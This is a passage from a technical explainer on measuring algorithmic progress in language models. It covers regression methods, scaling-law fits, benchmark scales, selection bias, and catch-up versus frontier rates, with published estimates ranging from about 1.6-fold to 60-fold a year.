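The derivation also requires software to have improved at a steady pace. If progress was speeding up, research effort was growing faster than difficulty, and dividing the growth rates gives too low an r. The estimate is too high if progress was slowing. For example, if λ is 0.6, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and the rate of software progress was rising by a fifth each year, an apparent r of 1.28 would correspond to a true value of almost 2. Ho and Whitfill assume a constant pace but consider the evidence for it weak. They suggest that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, which are post-trained to work through a problem before answering.

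A sudden hiring boom causes a related problem because software growth takes time to respond. If λ is 0.6 and research inputs grow by 0.86 log points a year, software growth closes half of the remaining gap to its new steady rate in about 16 months. Data from the first years after ChatGPT could therefore combine the new rate of staff growth with a rate of software progress that had not yet caught up.

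More data would help only if they showed a link between research and progress, and often they don't. Erdil and colleagues tested whether adding research inputs to the equation explained the record of progress better than setting λ to zero, which would mean research effort has no effect. In many practical cases, no measure of inputs significantly improved the fit. Research is clearly not useless, but inputs and efficiency have both tended to rise over time, so we can't tell from the data how much one depends on the other. Estimates of r therefore rely heavily on the equation and on prior assumptions.

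Jones wrote that equation for an economy in which the number of researchers and the level of productivity grow by a few per cent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. Ho and Whitfill note that the equation sets no limit on how much work researchers can do in parallel, so under it a large enough workforce could make unlimited progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

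### Is threefold too low?

Eth and Davidson regard the usual threefold rate as conservative because it comes from pretraining alone. Individual post-training techniques often give gains of more than fivefold in particular areas. The price of running a language model of a given quality had also been halving about every 3.6 months, although cheaper hardware and lower profit margins account for part of that fall. They settled on a doubling time of about six months for software efficiency, or fourfold a year. With research labour growing 2.4-fold, that gives an r of 1.6.

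Larger corrections are possible. Anthropic has informally estimated that post-training adds the equivalent of a threefold increase in training compute each year, on top of a gain of about 2.8-fold from better algorithms. Together, these would improve efficiency 8.4-fold a year and give an r of about 2.5. Anthropic published no reasoning for the post-training figure, so it adds little independent evidence.

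In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho estimates that total software progress, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Changing the rate from threefold to tenfold raises r from 1.28 to 2.68, because r depends on the logarithm of the yearly factor. That is slightly more than double, which is less than the several-fold increase Ho expects. Ho's range gives values of r from 0.8 to 4.5, so r could still be below 1.

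Ho also cautions that progress may have sped up only recently, with the rise of post-training. A tenfold rate would then be too high for the earlier years that most estimates of r cover. Growth in training compute may also have inflated the measured rate, and correcting for that would lower r. Counting post-training as software progress also means counting the work behind it as a research input. AI companies spend billions of dollars on training data and on simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, much of it with outside suppliers whose workers don't appear in OpenAI's headcount. If that spending has grown faster than staff numbers, a complete count of inputs would offset part of the increase in r.

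## How is a yearly rate estimated from past language models?

Ho and colleagues estimated their roughly threefold rate from the published results of past models. Newer models tend to have more training compute as well as better software, so a better score doesn't by itself show how much the software helped. A regression, which finds the equation that best fits a set of data, can separate the two effects if the data include the right mix of models.

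### A regression with four models

Suppose four invented models have taken the same test.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2020 | 1e22 | 40 |
| Beech | 2020 | 1e23 | 50 |
| Cedar | 2022 | 1e23 | 60 |
| Elm | 2022 | 1e24 | 74 |

Ash and Beech came out in the same year, so we assume they use the same software. Between them, ten times the compute added 10 points. Between Cedar and Elm, ten times the compute added 14 points. Beech and Cedar used equal compute, so we attribute the 10-point gain between them to two years of better software, or 5 points a year.

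A regression uses all four scores at once by fitting one equation:

score = constant + k × log₁₀(compute) + s × (years since 2020)

The best fit has the smallest total squared error. Here k is 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, s is 5 points a year, and the equation is off by one point for each model. A year of software progress therefore has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(5/12), so efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year.

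If the analyst left out the date, the best value of k would be 17. The models with more compute are also newer, so the estimate for compute would include some of the gain from software.

The effects of compute and software can be separated here because Beech and Cedar have the same compute but different dates. Suppose instead that one model had come out each year, with ten times the compute of the previous one and a score 17 points higher. Setting k to 12 and s to 5 would fit the scores perfectly, but so would setting k to 5 and s to 12, which implies that software improves about 250-fold a year. Real data fall between these two cases, since compute and software have mostly risen together.

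### Two hundred models and eleven years

Ho and colleagues measured performance by loss on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and the Penn Treebank, because researchers had reported it for many years. The two WikiText datasets consist of Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank is an older collection of mostly newspaper text. They gathered more than 400 models from about 200 papers and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. The method requires each model's loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data, which were all available for about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. The main analysis includes at most three models from any one paper, so that a paper reporting many similar models doesn't dominate the fit.

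The equation starts from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained to test it:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. A, B, α and β are constants, and this β is unrelated to the β in the research equation.

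Ho's team then assumed that better software acts like extra parameters and extra data, in amounts that grow exponentially with the calendar year:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are growth rates in log points a year. If g_D is 0.9, a model trained on 10 billion tokens has the same data term as a model from a year earlier trained on about 25 billion. Replacing N and D with N_eff and D_eff in the scaling law makes loss a function of model size, data and date.

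Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is:

6 × N_eff × D_eff = 6ND × e^((g_N + g_D) × t)

Multiplying the two exponentials adds their growth rates. Software therefore raises effective compute by g_N + g_D log points a year.

The paper's fitted coefficients are enough to recalculate the yearly rate. With the number of parameters fixed, the model-size term shrinks by about 0.4 per cent a year. Since α is 0.068, getting the same reduction from a larger model would take 0.004/0.068, or 0.06, log points of extra parameters. With the amount of data fixed, the data term shrinks by about 3.6 per cent a year. Since β is 0.040, getting that reduction from more data would take 0.036/0.040, or 0.90, log points of extra data. The sum is 0.96 log points, so efficiency grows 2.6-fold a year and the required compute halves every 8.7 months.

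The published figure is 8.4 months, the median from refitting the equation to 100 random resamplings of the data. The 95 per cent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, usually rounded to 5 to 14. These figures correspond to a yearly factor of 2.7, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

Almost all of the gain in this calculation comes from the data term, but the split between the two terms is unreliable. Neither yearly coefficient is statistically significantly different from zero. When one is high in a resampling, the other is low, and their combined effect on compute is much more stable than either part.

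### How firm is the eight-month figure?

Ho and colleagues tested about 90 variants of their equation by leaving out one language model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest. Their preferred variant omits E because the data were too noisy to estimate it. Putting E back changes the halving time only slightly, to 8.8 months.

The definition of training data matters more. The main result is based on dataset size, though developers sometimes train on the same text several times. Counting every token a model processes, including repeats, gives an estimate of 9.1 months, assuming one pass for models with no reported number. Excluding those roughly 90 models gives 3.5 months, with an interval of 1.4 to 20.9.

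When Ho's team pooled their ten best variants, the median doubling time for efficiency was 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. This interval corresponds to a gain of between 1.6-fold and 256-fold a year. The often-quoted range of 5 to 14 months is narrower because it was calculated as if the form of the equation were known.

In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho keeps the central estimate of threefold a year but widens the 95 per cent interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold, after a recalculation with updated data. These bounds correspond to halving times of about 21 months and 2 months. Parker Whitfill had also found a bug in the original code, but it made little difference to the numbers.

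A simpler method gives some support to the central estimate of eight months. Ho's team looked for later models that matched the loss of three well-known ones, and measured how quickly the compute needed to do so fell. It halved every 14.9 months for matching Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 6.9 months for Gopher. These halving times lie on both sides of eight months, but they differ by a factor of up to 2.5 depending on the reference model.

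The equation also assumes a constant rate for the whole period. To test this, the team allowed the rate to change at a chosen year. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, but the other dividing years they tried between 2016 and 2020 showed only slight increases. They found no strong evidence of an acceleration, though a test with so little data could easily miss a modest one.

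The equation included a separate term for transformers to estimate how much that architecture contributed. Its estimated compute-equivalent gain was about 7 (interval 3 to 46), equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

### Compute contributed more than software

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total software gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical compute used in training grew about a million-fold over the same period. Software therefore accounts for 4.3 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute. The software total is an extrapolation, since Ho and colleagues observed no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. A direct comparison would require huge models built with old methods, which early researchers are unlikely to have trained.

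They also estimated how much each factor had contributed to better predictions. This is difficult because the equation is nonlinear, so the benefit of better software depends on how large the models already are. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the factors in every possible order and averages the improvement each one brings.

Larger models account for 49 per cent, more data for 32 per cent and better software for 19 per cent of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network (the main type of language model before transformers) and GPT-3. Software accounts for only 7 per cent of the improvement between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3. Ho's team put software's share at 5 to 40 per cent across all the comparisons.

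Software's share can be small even when software is progressing quickly. Physical compute was growing about fourfold a year, and Ho and colleagues suggest that software's share fell because spending on compute began growing faster around 2018. They found no sign that software progress had slowed.

### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Loss on Wikipedia text is available for models from many years, but it only indirectly measures how well a model can write code or answer a scientist's questions. Benchmarks test these abilities more directly, but most are useful for only a short time. GPT-2 would score zero on a hard modern mathematics test, and recent models get nearly everything right on the tests that GPT-2 took.

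Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many short records into a long one. They gave every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty on the same scale, and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how quickly scores rise beyond that point, and it is low for benchmarks that mix easy and hard questions.

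Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. If an old model took only an easy benchmark and a new one took only a hard benchmark, a third model that took both shows how much harder the hard one is. The researchers fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using only models with scores on at least four of them. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1.

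On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.60 and a slope of 2, GPT-4 would score 50 per cent and GPT-5 would score 89 per cent. The most capable models have improved by about 0.55 units a year. The scale is built without using dates or compute, so comparing it with either is not circular.

To find the share due to software, Ho, Denain and colleagues used this equation:

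capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here b measures software quality, and k measures how much capability rises with compute. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's openly released models, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Models within each generation share the same algorithms and data but differ in compute. The average k was 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute raises capability by 0.39 units.

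Each model's b is its capability minus k × ln(training compute). Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Since k is 0.168, the yearly efficiency gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or a factor of about 6.

This calculation leaves out distilled models. Their training runs appear to use little compute because the compute that went into the larger model they learned from isn't counted. Including them also adds a fourth family to the estimate of k, and the result is then about 5.

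### Why the same data give 6, 20 and 10

The sixfold figure depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models from one company. The estimate is fourfold a year with the k of 0.20 from LLaMA 2, and about 20-fold with the k of 0.12 from LLaMA 3.1. A lower k raises the estimate because less of the rise in capability is due to compute, so b has to rise faster, and because each unit of b is then equivalent to more compute. The 95 per cent intervals for the three families together range from 1-fold to 50-fold. The researchers couldn't explain the low slope for LLaMA 3.1 and trust it less, but they had no strong reason to exclude it.

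Their second method gave 20-fold a year, with an interval of 7 to 40. It uses an ordinary regression, like the one for the four invented models, to estimate k and the yearly software trend together from models of all kinds. The trend was 0.37 units a year, so a 20-fold gain implies a k of about 0.12, the same as for LLaMA 3.1. With a k of 0.168, the same trend would give only about 9-fold. Because compute and software rose together, the data provide little evidence for distinguishing a high k with slow software progress from a low k with fast progress.

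The tenfold figure comes from direct observation. The researchers took bands of capability, each 0.3 units wide, and found the first model in each band. They then picked later models in the band that set a new low for training compute, and drew a trend line if there were at least three. Ten overlapping bands gave yearly gains from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of 10-fold.

This method needs no assumption about k, but a few unusual models can change the result a lot. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month, the yearly gain would be more than 200-million-fold. The researchers regard the direct estimates as a check on the main one.

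Estimating k from all models without allowing for the date gave a value of 0.22 and a gain of only 2.7-fold a year for the most capable models. As with the four invented models, leaving out the date makes compute look more powerful than it is, so the estimated gain is probably too low.

The estimate of 6 is the best justified of these figures, because comparing models with the same software is the most reliable way to isolate the effect of compute. It is higher than the threefold estimate from text prediction, but their intervals overlap. The two estimates also cover different periods and abilities, since the benchmark analysis uses models from 2023 onwards and its scores include some gains from post-training.

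### Published estimates for language models

Other researchers have used different data. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate a gain of about 3.5-fold a year from METR's time horizons. The highest figure is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which fits trend lines to the models that reached each capability level with the least compute.

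Some of the lowest figures come from controlled comparisons. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measures the gains from individual innovations by training small models with and without them. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, studies a public contest to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. He finds gains of 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed, and about 2.2-fold when he roughly accounts for better use of data.

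*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, based on the price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This estimate is for inference, so it doesn't confirm the threefold estimate for pretraining, even though the two match. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year, in a remark quoted in the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

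The disagreement hasn't narrowed. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on whether governments can restrain advanced AI, gives the range as 3-fold to 60-fold a year. In the table below, intervals are 95 per cent unless marked otherwise, and a dash means no figure is available.

| Source | Stage | Period | Capability measure | Gain a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining | 2012–2023 | Loss on WikiText and Penn Treebank | 2.7× | 1.8× to 6.3×; later 1.5× to 64× |
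| Ho, Denain and colleagues, model families | Mostly pretraining | 2023–2025 | 38 benchmarks on one scale | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, regression | Mostly pretraining | 2023–2025 | Same scale | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, direct observation | Mostly pretraining | 2023–2025 | Same scale | 10× | 2× to 400× (full range) |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 2019–2025 | METR time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 40× |
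| MIRI | Mostly pretraining | – | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 16× (median); 60× (weighted mean) | 2× to 200× (80 per cent, around an overall guess of 20×) |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining | 2012–2023 | Loss in training experiments | 2.2×, extrapolated to 1e23 FLOP | – |
| Gundlach | Pretraining | 2019–2026 | Compute to reach a fixed loss | 1.6×; 2.2× with data gains | – |
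| Anthropic | Post-training | – | Informal estimate | 3× | – |
| Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI | All training | Recent | Judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× (80 per cent) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Inference | – | Price of a given benchmark score | 3× | – |

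## Why can the same records support such different rates?

Ho, Denain and colleagues got software gains of fourfold, sixfold and twentyfold a year from one set of benchmark scores. The estimates differ mainly because release date and training compute rise together, a problem statisticians call collinearity.

Suppose capability rises by k for each log point of effective compute, while physical compute grows by m log points a year and software efficiency by g. The most capable models then improve by k(m + g) a year. The scores determine this total fairly precisely, at 0.55 units a year with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Compute in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, so m is about 1.5. Both k and g are still unknown, and different pairs of k and g can give the same total. The table gives g for three values of k that the researchers found.

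| k | Growth in effective compute, 0.55/k (log points a year) | Minus growth in physical compute | Software gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 3.5× |
| 0.168 | 3.27 | 1.77 | 5.9× |
| 0.12 | 4.58 | 3.08 | 22× |

The last column is close to the published results, so nearly all of the disagreement comes from k.

Estimating k from past records by regression requires models released at about the same time but trained with different amounts of compute. The text-prediction data of Ho and colleagues include many such models, and their compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude. But much of that spread comes from different organisations building the models, and a small research group may differ from a large company in ways other than budget.

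### When some laboratories have better software

The equation that Ho's team fitted gives all models released on the same date the same software quality, but in practice software quality differs between laboratories. *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) splits performance gains into scale, progress shared by all developers, technology particular to one developer, and differences between individual models. Among models below the frontier, shared and proprietary technology contributed about equally to efficiency gains.

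The efficiency gaps between laboratories may be large. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, compares models on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending to a short passage. It reports that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched the scores of two 2023 model families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with roughly a tenth of the compute. An AI model largely drafted the comment, so it is weak evidence. A reply suggested that Gopher had better training data, including far more books. Better data also counts as better software, so this is still a tenfold efficiency gap in favor of the older model, equal to about two years of progress at threefold a year.

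Parker Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how such differences can distort the measured rate. Laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, for example in small experiments. If algorithm quality affects that choice, the regression mixes the effect of better algorithms with the effect of more compute.

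A simple version of the argument starts with this equation:

capability = k(log C + g t + q)

C is training compute, t is the date in years and g is the true rate of software progress. The new term, q, is how far a laboratory's software is ahead of or behind the average for its date, in log points of compute. Nobody has a record of q, so the regression leaves it out. Part of q may still move with compute and date:

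q = δ log C + θ t + a remainder unrelated to either

Here δ is how much q changes with compute among models of the same date, and θ is how much it changes with the date among models of equal compute. Putting this into the first equation gives:

capability = k(1 + δ) log C + k(g + θ) t + k × remainder

The regression therefore reports k(1 + δ) as the effect of compute and k(g + θ) as the effect of a year. Analysts divide the second by the first to get the rate of software progress:

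estimated rate = (g + θ)/(1 + δ)

q measures each laboratory against the average for its date, so it has no overall trend. Compute grows by m log points a year, which changes the δ log C part of q by δm a year. θ must therefore equal −δm to cancel this change.

Suppose software efficiency truly grows threefold a year (g = 1.10) and compute grows fourfold (m = 1.39). Suppose also that laboratories with better software use less compute because they need less, with δ at −0.25. At any given date, a laboratory with ten times a rival's compute then has software only 0.56 times as efficient. θ is 0.35, and the regression gives a rate of (1.10 + 0.35)/0.75 = 1.93 log points, or 6.9-fold a year, which is more than double the true factor.

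Now suppose that the richest laboratories also have the best software, with δ at +0.25, so that ten times the compute goes with software 1.8 times as efficient. Then θ is −0.35, and the estimated rate is (1.10 − 0.35)/1.25 = 0.60 log points, or 1.8-fold a year. Here the regression attributes to compute gains that came from better software.

These differences between laboratories are modest, much smaller than the one the Gopher comparison suggests. Yet the results, 1.8-fold and 6.9-fold, are about as far apart as the ends of the text-prediction study's original confidence interval, which does not account for selection bias. The version Ho and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference has a wider 90 per cent interval, with halving times from 2 to 22 months, but that interval does not account for selection bias either.

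### Could the true rate be nine times slower?

Whitfill proved that when only dataset size matters, the bias has the opposite sign to the correlation between dataset size and hidden software quality, provided the correlation isn't too strongly negative. He doesn't claim to know which sign is right. Firms with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, in which case the published rate is too low. But if Anthropic had much better algorithms than xAI, it could release the better model with a modest amount of data and would have little reason to gather more, which would make the published rate too high.

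Whitfill ran simulations to see how large the bias could be, using the actual dataset sizes and dates from the text-prediction study. He set the true rate at 0.45 log points a year, or 1.6-fold, and made up the hidden differences in quality. The regression gave an estimate of 0.165 log points, or 1.2-fold, when the correlation between quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 0.93, or 2.5-fold, when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed that quality varies.

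His best-known number comes from a different comparison, between two estimates of the exponent on training data. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put it at about 0.37, while Anson Ho's team estimated about 0.04 from past models. The calculation of the software rate divides by this exponent, so if the experimental value is right and nothing else changes, the published rate is about nine times too high. The rate would fall from 0.96 log points a year, or roughly threefold progress, to 0.11, or about 11 per cent. The required compute would then take more than six years to halve, and software would hardly matter to a takeoff model. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

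Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection. One reason, given in the original paper, is that about 80 per cent of its models with known compute lie between 4e17 and 1e22 FLOP, where much of the data is consistent with either exponent.

The loss floor may be another reason. In the Chinchilla equation, the exponent describes only the loss above the floor E. The main fit by Ho's team has no floor, so its exponents describe the whole loss and have to be smaller. The team doubted this explanation because adding a floor barely changed the exponents. But the fitted floor was about zero, so this result is only weak evidence against the explanation. If the missing floor shrank the date coefficient along with the exponent, dividing one by the other would cancel much of the error.

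Selection bias can't plausibly account for the whole gap between the exponents either. δ would have to be about −0.89 to shrink 0.37 to 0.04, and a value that negative would also inflate the date coefficient. Correcting both gives a true rate of 0.10 − 0.89m log points a year, where m is now the growth rate of datasets. This rate is negative if datasets grew by more than about 12 per cent a year. They grew far faster than that, which would mean researchers were getting worse at using data. Some selection bias is likely, but the ninefold figure is poor evidence of its size.

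The coding error that Whitfill found in the study is a separate matter from selection bias, and fixing it changed little.

### Undisclosed compute and the shape of the equation

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so analysts have to estimate it. Even random errors in these estimates bias the result, because they weaken the measured relation between compute and capability. Compute then looks less useful than it is, and the regression attributes more of the improvement to software. In the formula, these errors act like a negative δ. If error makes up a fifth of the variation in recorded compute among models of the same date, a true gain of threefold a year looks like 5.6-fold. Unrecorded compute has a more direct effect, because the regression counts any growth in its share as better software.

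Researchers also choose the form of the equation. Ho's team tested some variants that let the scaling exponents differ or change over time. These typically explained 88 to 91 per cent of the variation in models left out of the fit, about as much as the preferred equation. The records therefore aren't enough to tell whether software shifts the scaling curve or changes its slope, which matters if some innovations work better at larger scale.

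The split between parameter efficiency and data efficiency, 0.06 and 0.90 log points a year in the main fit, is even less stable. When Ho's team kept every model from each paper and allowed for the similarity between them, the fitted coefficients implied 0.34 and 0.52, though the total hardly changed. Adding a term for the transformer changed the split to −0.44 and 1.90, which would mean that developers had become much worse at using parameters and far better at using data. Model size and dataset size, the two parts of compute, have grown together, so they are collinear, as compute and date are.

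### Tests that change what they measure

The short useful life of most benchmarks makes collinearity worse, because it leaves fewer chances to compare models of similar size from different dates.

Older tests cover more years, but researchers change how they run them. Loss is usually reported as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Ho's team estimated that a year of software progress lowers perplexity by about 10 per cent. In one older network, switching from whole words to pieces of words lowered it by about 30 per cent, which looks like more than three years of progress. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a GPT-3-style model lowered its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59, a similar drop. The team argues that such changes can't explain a 10 per cent improvement every year. That seems right for the overall trend, though a one-off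 change could still distort a comparison over a few years.

Test questions can also leak into the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small models on text containing copies of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and estimated how much compute a model trained without those copies would need to match their loss on the problems. In some cases the compute-equivalent gain from contamination was unlimited, because the contaminated models reached a lower loss than the clean scaling curve approaches at infinite compute. Longer training on fresh text reduced the advantage, especially in larger models, so the effect on real systems may be much smaller.

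Developers can train for a benchmark without copying its questions. Claude models do better on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, than their overall capability predicts, while Gemini models do better on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Ho, Denain and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google DeepMind optimise for different things. Specialisation doesn't distort the measured rate if it reflects real skill and the mix of tests is fair. But if newer models increasingly train for the tests themselves, θ is positive and the measured rate is too high. If a third of the yearly rise in software quality on the combined benchmark scale came from such training, the estimate would fall from about sixfold to a little over threefold. Anson Ho thinks the problem should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, since models carry much of what they learn over to other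 tasks.

### Why several times a year remains plausible

Ho's main reply to these criticisms is that different methods all give gains of several times a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the methods rely on overlapping records and share the same weaknesses. The estimates that take the slope k from families of models are better evidence, because differences between laboratories can't bias a slope measured within one family. Subtracting the effect of compute then leaves the trend over time, g t, plus the laboratory differences, q. These differences average out as long as the record doesn't shift towards better or worse laboratories over time.

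Three months after his critique, Whitfill used this approach with colleagues. They compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that METR's time horizon rises by 0.454 per cent for each 1 per cent of extra compute. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months, or grown by 1.19 log points a year, so effective compute must have grown by about 1.19/0.454 = 2.6 log points a year. They subtracted the growth in physical compute, which left 1.27 log points a year for software, or 3.5-fold growth.

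The result depends heavily on the slope. A slope one-fifth lower would give nearly sevenfold, and one a fifth higher would give about 2.3-fold. Whitfill and colleagues urge caution because they had only two families to study. They also found hints that the slope falls at high compute, which would mean that software accounts for more of the recent gains.

Comparing two models trained with about the same amount of compute requires less statistics. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, are one such pair. The newer model has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation. It scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. To convert this difference into an efficiency gain, analysts looked at how MMLU scores had risen with pretraining compute among OpenAI's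 models that don't reason before answering. They estimated a gain of 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

One developer made both models, so the comparison avoids differences between rival laboratories. Its range is still wide, since 2-fold a year compounds to 32-fold over five years and 5-fold a year to about 3,000-fold. The comparison also relies on a single test and omits any compute used to prepare the newer model's training data.

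Ho's February 2026 estimate is tenfold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold. He bases it on the agreement between methods, similar findings for image classifiers, Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold, and the GPT-3 comparison. Most of this evidence suggests a rate below tenfold, but it captures little of the post-training progress that Ho's figure includes. There isn't enough public data on post-training compute to measure its trend. Ho's essay includes no calculation of the tenfold figure, and he jokes that his answer might change from day to day, so the range is more useful than the central figure.

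### What an experiment could identify

Whitfill suggests avoiding the selection problem by assigning compute or algorithms at random. Researchers could train models with complete training recipes from 2020 and 2025, each at several levels of compute, and test them all on questions written afterwards. Because the researchers would set the compute, software quality couldn't influence it, and δ would be zero by design. The results would give k for each recipe, the compute-equivalent gain at each scale, and any change in the gain as compute grows. Training the old algorithms on the new data, and the new algorithms on the old data, would separate the contributions of algorithms and data.

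Past records can't supply these comparisons because nobody trained the models they require. We don't know, for example, how GPT-4 would have performed with ten times the compute and the techniques of its day. Researchers have run experiments on a smaller scale. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* reports a combined gain of less than tenfold from most of the innovations tested individually.

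Whitfill also suggests finding an event that changed a laboratory's compute for reasons unrelated to its software. Economists call such an event an instrument. A factory fire that delayed a shipment of chips might qualify. Export controls probably wouldn't, though they look better documented, because a laboratory that can't buy chips has a strong reason to improve its software.

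## Is catching up with an old capability the same as advancing the frontier?

Whitfill's proposed experiments would also separate two rates that forecasters often treat as one. Catch-up progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the contribution of software improvements to reaching capabilities that no model has yet. Forecasting how soon a small developer could afford today's best capability requires the catch-up rate, while forecasting how much further software improvements will take the leading developer next year requires the frontier rate.

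### Why we can observe only catch-up progress

We can measure catch-up progress by comparing GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 after training it with about 2.1e25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, does better than GPT-4 on MMLU and other tests and took about 3.4e24 FLOP to train. The compute needed to match GPT-4 therefore fell at least sixfold in 21 months, or about 2.8-fold a year.

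No such pair exists for frontier progress. If a leading developer reaches a new capability in 2025 with 1e26 FLOP, we would have to know how much compute 2023 software would have needed to reach it in order to measure the efficiency gain. If somebody had already trained a model with the 2023 software and that much compute, it would have reached the capability first, and the 2025 model would only have been catching up. Researchers usually train small models with the old software instead and extrapolate their scaling curve.

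If better software cut the compute needed for every capability level by the same factor, the catch-up rate and the rate of frontier progress would be equal. They differ when a follower has help that the leader lacks. In a hypothetical example, a leader reaches some score in 2023 with 1e25 FLOP. A follower matches it in 2025 with 1e23 FLOP, partly by training on the leader's outputs, so the catch-up rate is tenfold a year. Also in 2025, the leader trains a better model with 1e26 FLOP that would have taken 9e26 FLOP with its 2023 software, so frontier progress is only threefold a year.

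### Sixteenfold or sixtyfold a year

Aaron Scher estimated the catch-up rate for recent models in a December 2025 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, corrected a few entries, and kept only models whose compute estimates Epoch rates as confident or likely. He measured capability with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At the time, the index averaged scores on ten benchmarks.

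For every fifth point on the index, Scher found the first model to reach that score, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time. The slope is the catch-up rate at that score.

| Index score | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute | Scher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023 – Aug 2025 | 16× | 5 |
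| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023 – Jul 2025 | 9× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024 – Jul 2025 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024 – Sep 2025 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025 – Sep 2025 | 17× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 30,000× | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 2× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 11× | 0 |
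| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025 – Sep 2025 | 6× | 0 |

The median slope is a 16-fold fall a year. Scher also calculated a mean using the subjective weights in the last column, which excludes the scores whose line is fitted to only two models. This weighted mean is 1.76 orders of magnitude, or 57-fold, a year, which he rounds to 60.

Two rows account for nearly all of the difference between the median of 16-fold and the weighted mean of 57-fold. Without the row with a score of 45, the weighted mean drops to about 25-fold. Without the row with a score of 25 as well, it drops to 17-fold, almost the same as the median. The median is therefore a much better summary of the table.

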